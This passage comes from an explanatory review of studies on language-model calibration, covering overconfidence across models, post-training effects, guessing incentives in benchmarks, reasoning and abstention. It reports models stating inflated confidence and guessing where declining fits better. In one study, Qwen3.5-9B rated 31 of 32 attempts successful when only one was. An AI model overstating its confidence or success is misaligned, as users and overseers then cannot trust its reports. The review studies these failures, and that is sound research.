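One of these problems arises when the same score is used to measure both skill and overconfidence, because bad luck then makes a person look both less skilled and more overconfident. *Skill and self-knowledge* avoided this by measuring skill on a separate block of trials. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of −0.42 between skill and the error in estimating one's own score, and −0.53 when people estimated how they ranked against others. When the study separated the influence of performance from that of self-knowledge, performance accounted for the overwhelming majority of the effect, while differences in self-knowledge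 had a negligible influence or slightly reduced it.

Researchers have also since questioned the original method of sorting people into quarters by score and comparing the averages. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, a study of how people estimate their own intelligence, reviews that criticism, and *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* states its result in its title.

Defenders of the effect reply that regression to the mean can't explain everything in the original paper. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, which extends the idea to looks, cites dozens of replications and the third and fourth of Kruger and Dunning's studies. In the third, high scorers in grammar corrected their estimates of their rank after seeing other students' answers, but low scorers didn't. In the fourth, a short lesson in logic helped low scorers recognise how badly they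 had done, which regression doesn't predict.

Only part of the dispute about people applies to language models. Luck matters much less, because a model's accuracy on 1,500 questions is uncertain by only about a percentage point. But marking errors and confidence that hardly varies matter as much as they do for people. When a program marks a right answer wrong, the model looks both weaker and more overconfident, as a student does after bad luck on a test.

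### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* tests whether weaker models are more overconfident than stronger ones, and whether a single model is more overconfident in the subjects it is worse at. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages: GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mistral 7B, Phi-3 and Phi-4. Most of the common languages had 1,000 questions each, while the rare ones had as few as 90.

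The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 with its answer. For relative confidence, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering correctly. The study used these choices to calculate a rating for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results, then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1.

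Comparisons between models and within a single model both found more overconfidence where performance was weaker. Mistral and Phi-3, which were among the weaker models, overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was close to its accuracy. Within a model, overconfidence was higher for rare programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than for Python and JavaScript.

The result within models is believable because other studies have found the same hard-easy effect with other questions, but the same objection about subtraction applies to it. The study also reports that the pattern was less apparent in Mistral and Phi-3, which overestimated their performance in general. That fits poorly with its conclusion that less competent models have a stronger bias.

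The evidence across models is much thinner. It consists mainly of a graph of six models, and the statistics offered in support have three problems, which we found by checking the tables:

- **They measure something else.** The correlations are between true performance and absolute minus relative confidence, not confidence minus accuracy. They are also positive (0.775 by rank), and the study itself says that overestimation was higher where performance was higher. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger effect.
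- **The results for models repeat those for languages.** All three correlations and all three p-values are identical. One p-value is about 0.00000002, which fits 37 languages. With six models, even a perfect rank correlation couldn't have a p-value below about 0.003.
- **Relative confidence isn't a probability.** A rating of 0.6 places a question between the model's least and most confident ones. It doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, so a rating below accuracy doesn't show underconfidence.

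The study treated different personas, repeated samples and ten rewordings of the prompt as separate participants to make up for its small number of models. This can show whether a result holds when the wording changes, but ten prompts to one model don't show how weak and strong models differ. The study also reported that extra training in one programming language strengthened the effect, but that result relies on the same doubtful measure.

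The study leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical. It suggests training models in different ways and checking whether skill and self-assessment improve together, much as Kruger and Dunning tested whether a lesson in logic improved people's self-assessment.

### Comparisons that subtraction can't explain

If every model has the same accuracy, accuracy can't explain differences in overconfidence. Two benchmarks in Michael and colleagues' results come close to this. On LifeEval, which asks about age at death, ten of the 11 models had nearly the same score. On HaluEval, the models judged supplied answers, so the share of true answers was 52.1% for every model.

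We ranked the 11 models by their average accuracy on the other four question sets and compared this with their overconfidence on LifeEval. The rank correlation was −0.70, or −0.64 without Llama 3.1 8B, the one model with a lower LifeEval score. The three weakest models, Claude Haiku 3 and the two Llama models, were overconfident by 11 to 27 points, and the four strongest by zero to 10. On HaluEval the correlation was −0.65. Ranking models on separate questions resembles the use of a separate block of trials in *Skill and self-knowledge*. The results suggest that weaker models tend to state more confidence than they should, beyond the effect of calculating overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence.

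The evidence is still modest. We chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it covers only 11 models from five developers. The four strongest models were also the ones that behaved like reasoning models on the LSAT puzzles, so reasoning could explain the difference as well as strength could. Three of those four may have memorised the life tables. There are also large exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4, which was fifth in accuracy but the most overconfident model on HaluEval, at 44 points.

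*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study by Wen and colleagues in which larger models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, while smaller models were overconfident throughout. In Michael and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 8B fits the description of smaller models, but Claude Haiku 3 doesn't. It was the second least accurate model on SciQ and the SAT, yet it was underconfident by 10 and 21 points respectively.

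#### Agents at a command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) provides the strongest support for a real difference. It tested three models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or setting up a service. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, represented leading models. The others were Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training on such tasks. Each model estimated its chance of success from a description of the task, then made 32 separate attempts.

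We calculated the mean confidence in this table by adding the success rate to the published overconfidence. TBLite has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 harder ones.

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 72.8% | 86 | +13 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench | 62.3% | 77 | +15 |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55.1% | 77 | +22 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench | 31.5% | 56 | +24 |
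| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42.0% | 80 | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench | 21.6% | 63 | +41 |

On both benchmarks, the weaker the model, the more overconfident it was. When the tasks got harder, however, each model lowered its confidence by nearly as much as its success rate fell, so its overconfidence grew by only two or three points. Each model seems to overestimate its success rate by its own fairly constant amount.

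Differences in success rate alone don't explain the differences in overconfidence. Tmax-9B succeeded on 31.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and was overconfident by 24 points. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42.0% of the TBLite tasks but was overconfident by 38 points, even though subtracting a higher success rate from the same confidence would give a smaller gap.

Tmax-9B is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. On TBLite, its success rate was 13 points higher and its confidence slightly lower. Kruger and Dunning's account would predict the same changes in people who are given a lesson in the subject. This is only one pair of models, though, and the training may have changed how the model states confidence for reasons unrelated to its improved skill.

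Suvarna and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise a successful attempt. They had all three models score the same 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at each task, then checked whether the attempt each model scored highest had worked. Because the attempts were the same, differences in the models' own success rates couldn't affect what they judged.

| How the attempt was picked | Success rate, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench |
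|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| By Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| By Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| By a perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% |

GLM-5.2 got 53% of the possible improvement over a random pick on TBLite, while the small models got 28% and 31%. The models ranked in the same order on Terminal-Bench. The gap between small and large models also remained when the attempts came from Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2.

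On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. This resembles the effect Kruger and Dunning described, in which people who lack a skill also fail to notice their mistakes. But the scores measure how well a model judges finished attempts, often another model's, rather than how confident it is in its own answers. The comparison also covers only three models, two of them closely related.

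#### Evidence on the other side

In Nel's forecasting test, five models had accuracies within five points of each other, so differences in accuracy can explain little of the variation in their gaps between confidence and accuracy. The least accurate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had the second smallest gap. Kimi K2 had the second highest accuracy, 67.1%, and a gap of 12 points, which is another reason to doubt its 23.3% accuracy in Ghosh and Panday's study.

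Results on discrimination are mixed as well. In Cacioli's atlas of 33 models, Gemma 3 1B got only 39% of the questions right, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models were mostly among the better ones at telling them apart. But in his comparison of four small models on TriviaQA, the least accurate model had the most informative confidence.

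Given this evidence, there is likely some real difference in calibration between very small models and leading ones. But there is little sign that accuracy reliably predicts which of two good models is better calibrated.

### A test that could separate the two

A better experiment would give each model questions that are equally hard for that model. The obvious way is to pick questions according to whether the model got them right, but this would distort the result just as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam does. The following procedure avoids that:

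1. Check the raw replies of any model whose accuracy is below chance or far below its published score.
2. Split a large benchmark at random into two halves, and use one half to estimate each model's accuracy in each subject.
3. From the other half, draw a mix of subjects for each model on which it should get about 70% right. A weak model gets more of its good subjects, and a strong one more of its bad subjects.
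4. Compare the models' mean confidence and AUROC on these mixes.
5. Repeat with a different target, such as 50%, in case weaker models are overconfident only on questions that they find hard.

Giving weak and strong models different mixes of questions lets us compare them at the same accuracy. If confidence doesn't vary between models, they will be about equally overconfident in this test. If weaker models are worse at judging themselves, they will still be more overconfident or have a lower AUROC. Studies should report AUROC in either case. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence stated before and after reasoning, reports it alongside ECE and the Brier score. The main weakness of matching accuracy this way is that the mixes will differ in subject matter. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported a matched test of this kind in people, in which the stronger students were at most slightly better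 calibrated.

The number of models matters more than the number of questions. If the true correlation between strength and overconfidence were −0.5, a study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Even that number assumes the models are independent, but several versions of Claude or Gemini share much of their training and probably the way they state confidence.

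### Does the cause matter?

Ghosh and Panday argue that weak models like these are especially dangerous because they express high confidence when they are most likely to be wrong. Most of the criticism above doesn't affect this practical warning, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with human psychology. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right, its users will get 40 confident mistakes in every 100 answers, whether the cause is poor self-assessment or a habit of writing 95.

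The right response to overconfidence depends on its cause. If a model always states 95% confidence but is right only about 60% of the time on a certain kind of question, a user can discover this by grading a sample of its answers and correct for it, though the correction won't show which answers are wrong. If a weak model also rates nearly all its failures as successes, as Qwen3.5-9B did on one task, adjusting its confidence figures won't help, and something else has to check its work. If the grading program made the mistakes, the model may not be weak, and a buyer who rejected Kimi K2 because of its 23.3% result would have been misled by a grading error.

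## Why accuracy and calibration come apart

Accuracy and calibration do not always improve together because the stages of a model's training reward different things. Text prediction, which produces a base model, rewards probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs. Most post-training, the training that follows, rewards only the answer, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

### Text prediction

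During the first stage, called pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in the training text a certain kind of question is followed by answer A 70% of the time and by answer B 30% of the time. The average penalty depends on the probability that the model gives to A:

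| Probability given to A | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 95% | 0.93 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives the true share, 70%, as its probability, so it can't gain by exaggerating. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. If a model's probabilities for the texts it rates as likely were too high or too low overall, multiplying them all by one factor would reduce the penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore finish pretraining without such an error.

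Early measurements found base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two examples, a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's report on GPT-4. In the GPT-4 graphs, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely match how often each is right, but they no longer do after reinforcement learning.

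A well-calibrated text predictor can still be a poor source of facts. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, the correct probability for each date is about 1 in 365. A model that writes a date will almost always be wrong, even if its probabilities are correct. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

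A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), concludes that a model that doesn't invent facts should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. If it answers "I don't know" to every obscure birthday question, its answers no longer match the text it learned from. The model could still state well-calibrated confidence in the answers it does give.

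### What post-training rewards

Post-training usually has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to produce the kind of answer people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each final answer and rewards the model only if that answer is correct.

Suppose a question has a 70% chance that the answer is A and a 30% chance that it is B, and training rewards the model only for correct answers. If the model writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always writes A, it is right 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of writing A toward 100%. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but the token probability of A goes from correct to 30 points too high. At a temperature of zero, the model would already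 have written A every time, so accuracy stays the same and only calibration gets worse.

Experiments that follow one model through its training show this happening. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compared the published stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B, and did the same for a Mistral model. Preference training and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of confident errors, by 13.7 in the largest case. This is better evidence than a comparison of different companies' models because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. But a ratio like this can be large simply because the base model made few confident errors.

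*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found a shift in the same direction on maths problems, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised confidence and worsened overconfidence. The models already had ECEs above 0.3 before this training, so base models' good calibration on multiple-choice answer letters doesn't extend to every task.

Not all post-training harms calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning restored well-calibrated confidence. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but left AUROC nearly unchanged at 0.809, and preference training lowered it to 0.785. Preference training also reduced ECE, but only because the model got more questions right. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning data, the training data included examples of the model judging its own answers, so the result shows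 that supervised training can repair calibration when the data includes such examples.

Preference training may also reward confident wording directly. Developers often train a separate program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues which found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. A model trained to get high scores from such a reward model would learn to sound confident. Tests have found this bias in some reward models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of a commercial model's overconfidence comes from it.

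### Six models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the overall effect of post-training in six open models whose developers publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions. They used MMLU questions and read the token probabilities of the four option letters. They tested each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the same plain text as the base model and once in the chat format, which marks who is speaking.

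| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain text | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
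| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by 4.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.158. Instruction tuning accounts for 0.131 of the increase in ECE and the chat format for only 0.027.

These ECEs cover all four options on each question, so they aren't comparable with figures for chosen answers only. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, they always average 25%, and exactly a quarter of the options are right, so confidence can't be too high on average. A high ECE here means the probabilities are too near 100% for one option and too near zero for the others.

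The test also used only part of MMLU. Of the 18 published accuracies, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, so by our calculation the models answered 285 questions, five from each of the 57 subjects, instead of the full 14,042. That makes Qwen3 30B's gain in accuracy only five more correct answers. Most of the increases in ECE are far too large to be chance, but the accuracy gains of individual models are uncertain.

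### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. They did this for all four options and asked for confidence in three ways.

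The next table gives the average ECE of the six models, with the base versions for comparison. In the first row, confidence is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| How the model gave its confidence | Base version | Answer shown as the model's | Answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
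| A percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's. Flattery would have had the opposite effect. One fix that needs no retraining is to copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right. With the worded scale, this brought average ECE below that of the base versions.

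The fix helps some models much more than others. With percentages, it cut Qwen3 30B's ECE from 0.676 to 0.329, but Llama 3.1 70B's only from 0.414 to 0.394, a difference that could be chance. The fix also lowered ECE on maths problems, questions about misconceptions and MMLU questions without options, by an average of 0.06 to 0.18. It lowered GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.08 to 0.11.

Two features of the design weaken the explanation that models favour their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, so the model had not chosen at least three of them. The prompts for percentages and words also differ in wording as well as speaker, since one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". Neither point affects the practical result, because a user can copy the whole prompt.

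A bigger limitation is that the fix mainly lowers confidence. Even when the answer was presented as the user's, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, instead of 100%. Lowering confidence helps an overconfident model but would probably hurt one that is already underconfident, as o3 was on SAT reading questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also didn't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the new confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

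### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues' explanation focuses more on tests than on training methods. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right scores an average of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points for answering and zero for declining.

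| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, answering is always better than saying "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is above 75%. In general, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes it worth answering only when that chance is greater than *t*. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a rule in the questions of existing benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

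The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy, but if we subtract one point for each wrong answer, it scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

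Guessing raises a model's expected score on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, but the claim that such leaderboards have made models guess is an inference about how companies behave. Nobody has developed the same model twice, once for that kind of leaderboard and once for one that penalizes wrong answers, to see whether the results differ.

In an experiment added to the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model that wrong answers lose points therefore reduces guessing but does not remove overconfidence.

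They also tried a simple remedy, having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a company that judges models by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, though the procedure was slightly different when there was no penalty.

This argument explains why models answer when they should decline. It explains less about the confidence they state, because a model could guess on every question and still report 20% confidence without lowering its score. GPT-5 behaved similarly. Its confidence figures were informative on ConfidenceBench, but it guessed at a high rate on AA-Omniscience.

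### What longer reasoning changes

Reasoning seems to improve some measures of confidence and worsen others. On LifeEval, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models of similar accuracy, though the two groups also differed in age and size. KalshiBench reported the opposite, but rechecking removed most of the evidence for that claim. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) cites two 2025 studies, one by Podolak and Verma and one by Yoon and colleagues, in which reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately the longer they reasoned first.

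Written reasoning tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities in most cases, for example from 0.047 to 0.200 for one model on visual maths problems. But it lowered the ECE of agreement between repeated answers in all 16 pairings of model and dataset. Token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of the 16 pairings without reasoning, and agreement was the best in 13 with reasoning. Using only one of these measures would have led to a misleading conclusion about how reasoning affects calibration.

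It also matters when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured it before, during and after reasoning. A model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned, but its confidence afterwards was the most useful for picking out reliable attempts. Supervised fine-tuning made finished attempts look alike, so confidence was less useful for telling good ones from bad.

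Evidence that reasoning raises stated confidence too much is weaker. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* reports that a larger reasoning budget raised confidence more than accuracy, but only in small models on questions designed to trick them, and fewer than half of the replies were usable. The paper presents the effect as an observation, not a general law.

Reasoning models do clearly worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions with no proper answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining on average, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

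*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, yet the models still fail to decline unsolvable ones, so the problem doesn't seem to be a lack of information. Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning are not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models and found that training for reasoning made models mention uncertainty more often, but those mentions were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common with wrong answers.

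These results are consistent with each other if reasoning helps by giving the model evidence. A model that has worked through a problem can base its confidence on how the attempt went. On an unanswerable question, it has no successful attempt to compare with, and training that rewards only correct final answers gives it no incentive to abstain. The claim about training is conjecture, because AbstentionBench compares finished models and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

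### Training a model to state its confidence

If calibration suffers because training ignores it, training for it should help. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B:

1. The model answers each training question several times, and the researchers record its most common answer and how often the replies agree.
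2. They look up how often answers with that level of agreement are right. If answers with 80% agreement are right 55% of the time, the target confidence is 55.
3. They train the model to give its most common answer together with the target confidence.

GPT-4.1-mini learned no new answers from training on the first three question sets together, and its accuracy stayed about the same. MetaMedQA covers medicine, and LegalBench covers law.

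| Question set | In the training? | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA | no | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA | no | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | no | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The improvement was large on new questions from the same sets, but on unfamiliar sets AUROC rose by only four to six points, and calibration on TruthfulQA got worse.

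The high starting ECE of 0.75 exaggerates the gains. An overconfident model with that ECE can't be right more than about 25% of the time, and even GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K in 2023, so GPT-4.1-mini probably had to answer these maths problems without working through them. A model used normally would have had much less overconfidence to remove.

Without the second step, the model learned to report raw agreement, and its AUROCs were nearly the same but its ECEs were 0.25 to 0.40. The model used the agreement between its replies to learn which answers were doubtful, and the answer key to learn how low its stated confidence should be. Only the latter depends on how hard the training questions were, which may be why calibration transferred unevenly.

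Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Getting better at these comparisons didn't improve the models' confidence figures for single questions, nor did getting better at the confidence figures improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks together worked better than training on single questions alone, and gave ECEs of 0.13 to 0.15 on the three unfamiliar sets. But for Llama, the joint training made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

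#### What the trained confidence measures

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model learns from such training. They trained each of ten modestly sized open models to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on different topics from those used in training.

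They compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gave to the right option. The other was consistency, a measure of how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

**Consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M***

*H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *M* is the number of options. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Its accuracy is 90% if the first option is right and 5% if the second is right. Its consistency is 0.69 in both cases by our calculation, so confidence based on consistency would also be the same.

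Before training, stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Yax and colleagues read the post-training confidence from an added component instead of asking for it in words. Whether confidence correlated more with accuracy or consistency depended on the questions. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

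The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from new specialities. Across all five versions of the datasets, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medical questions.

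Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned both how well they do on particular kinds of question and how to report the consistency of their own answers, and that only the second carries over to other kinds of question. Reporting consistency is useful because consistent answers are more often right, but it fails on the most dangerous errors, where a model keeps picking the same wrong answer. On many medical questions of this kind, the trained models' confidence was far too high, and it never fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

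The experiment covers small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models may learn more. Its results still suggest testing calibration training on questions unlike those used in training, and analyzing the model's repeated errors separately.

#### Rewarding calibration during reinforcement learning

Another approach adds calibration to the reward. *CALIBER* describes the RLCR method, which rewards a model both for answering correctly and for stating a confidence afterwards that matches the outcome. CALIBER also trains the model to state its confidence before reasoning, using the share of its attempts that succeed as the target. When all the rewards applied from the start, these early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered, so CALIBER trains them alone first.

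*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that existing methods that optimise accuracy and calibration together reduce overconfidence but noticeably lower accuracy. If so, a company that competes on accuracy has the same reason to avoid these methods as it has to avoid letting its models decline to answer questions.

### Knowledge of itself or of the question

A model's confidence might reflect its own knowledge, or only how hard a question looks to models in general. To try to separate the two, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. The models had to say yes or no before attempting each question.

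Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. If GPT-4o predicts that it can answer a question and Claude predicts that it can't, GPT-4o should do better on that question, provided both models predict their own performance accurately. The researchers measured this relationship on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths, and it disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy.

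The exception was a set of competition maths problems, with an average of 0.072. The relation there came almost entirely from pairs of a reasoning model and a model without reasoning training. Many of the reasoning models had solved the problem while assessing whether they could, which made their confidence informative. Confidence obtained this way doesn't help someone decide whether to pay for a solution attempt, because the model has already made one.

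Other models' judgments were usually better than a model's own at predicting whether its answer was right. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments, averaged over 20 tries, distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgment of all the models. For GPT-4o on competition maths, the figures were 0.63 and 0.74.

A shared sense of difficulty would explain much of why accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. If confidence depends on how hard a question looks, a model that learns to answer more questions won't become more confident on exactly those questions. The shared judgment of difficulty also isn't very good. On general-knowledge questions, it had a correlation of 0.59 with how well models did, but only 0.23 after Moran and Whiting removed questions on which nearly all models agreed.

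A yes-or-no question, however, gets the same answer from a model that is 55% sure as from one that is 95% sure. In three of the six tests, a crude statistical model that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted its success better than its yes-or-no answer did. The models also judged themselves before answering, whereas in most comparisons they do so afterwards. Moran and Whiting cite a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could. The result is therefore good evidence that models without such training show little knowledge of their particular strengths when asked in this way, but weaker evidence that they have none.

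Models differ in how readily they say yes. Their rates of saying yes on different tests typically correlated at about 0.5, so a model that is confident on one test tends to be confident on others. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also found differences in confidence on a task that involved judging the age of a text's author, with the mean confidence of six recent models ranging from 62 to 88. Within each model, confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, and it was a better guide to which model had given the answer. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, which were more confident when they were wrong.

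### Differences between companies

Moran and Whiting found Google's Gemini models the most overconfident of the families they tested, and Anthropic's models had the highest average AUROC in Cacioli's atlas. No published experiment tests whether such differences come from what each company aims for in training. Models from two companies differ in their data, size, rewards and default settings, and the companies rarely publish enough detail to separate their effects. Cacioli had to withdraw a similar conclusion about two OpenAI models.

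Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training harms calibration because developers don't measure it. This is plausible and fits the experiments on rewards, but those experiments show how a reward affects a model, not why a company chose that reward. A proper test would start from one base model, use the same data and change only the reward, as *Know When You're Wrong* did with a 4-billion-parameter model. Nobody has published such a test for a leading commercial model.

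## What a comparison can support in high-stakes use

A comparison of models can help an organisation decide which ones to try, but it can't show what level of confidence makes an answer safe to use. Finding that level requires tests on the organisation's own cases and with its own staff. For example, a hospital might want a tool to answer doctors' clinical questions. If the model's confidence is high enough, the answer would go straight to the doctor who asked. Otherwise the case would go to a specialist.

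### Setting a threshold

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two hypothetical models, A and B, and accepts every answer given with at least 90% confidence. Model A always gives 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, so out of 1,000 cases the hospital would accept all 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Model B gives 90% confidence in half the cases and 50% in the other half, and is right at those rates. With model B, the hospital would accept 500 answers, 50 of them wrong, and refer the other 500 cases.

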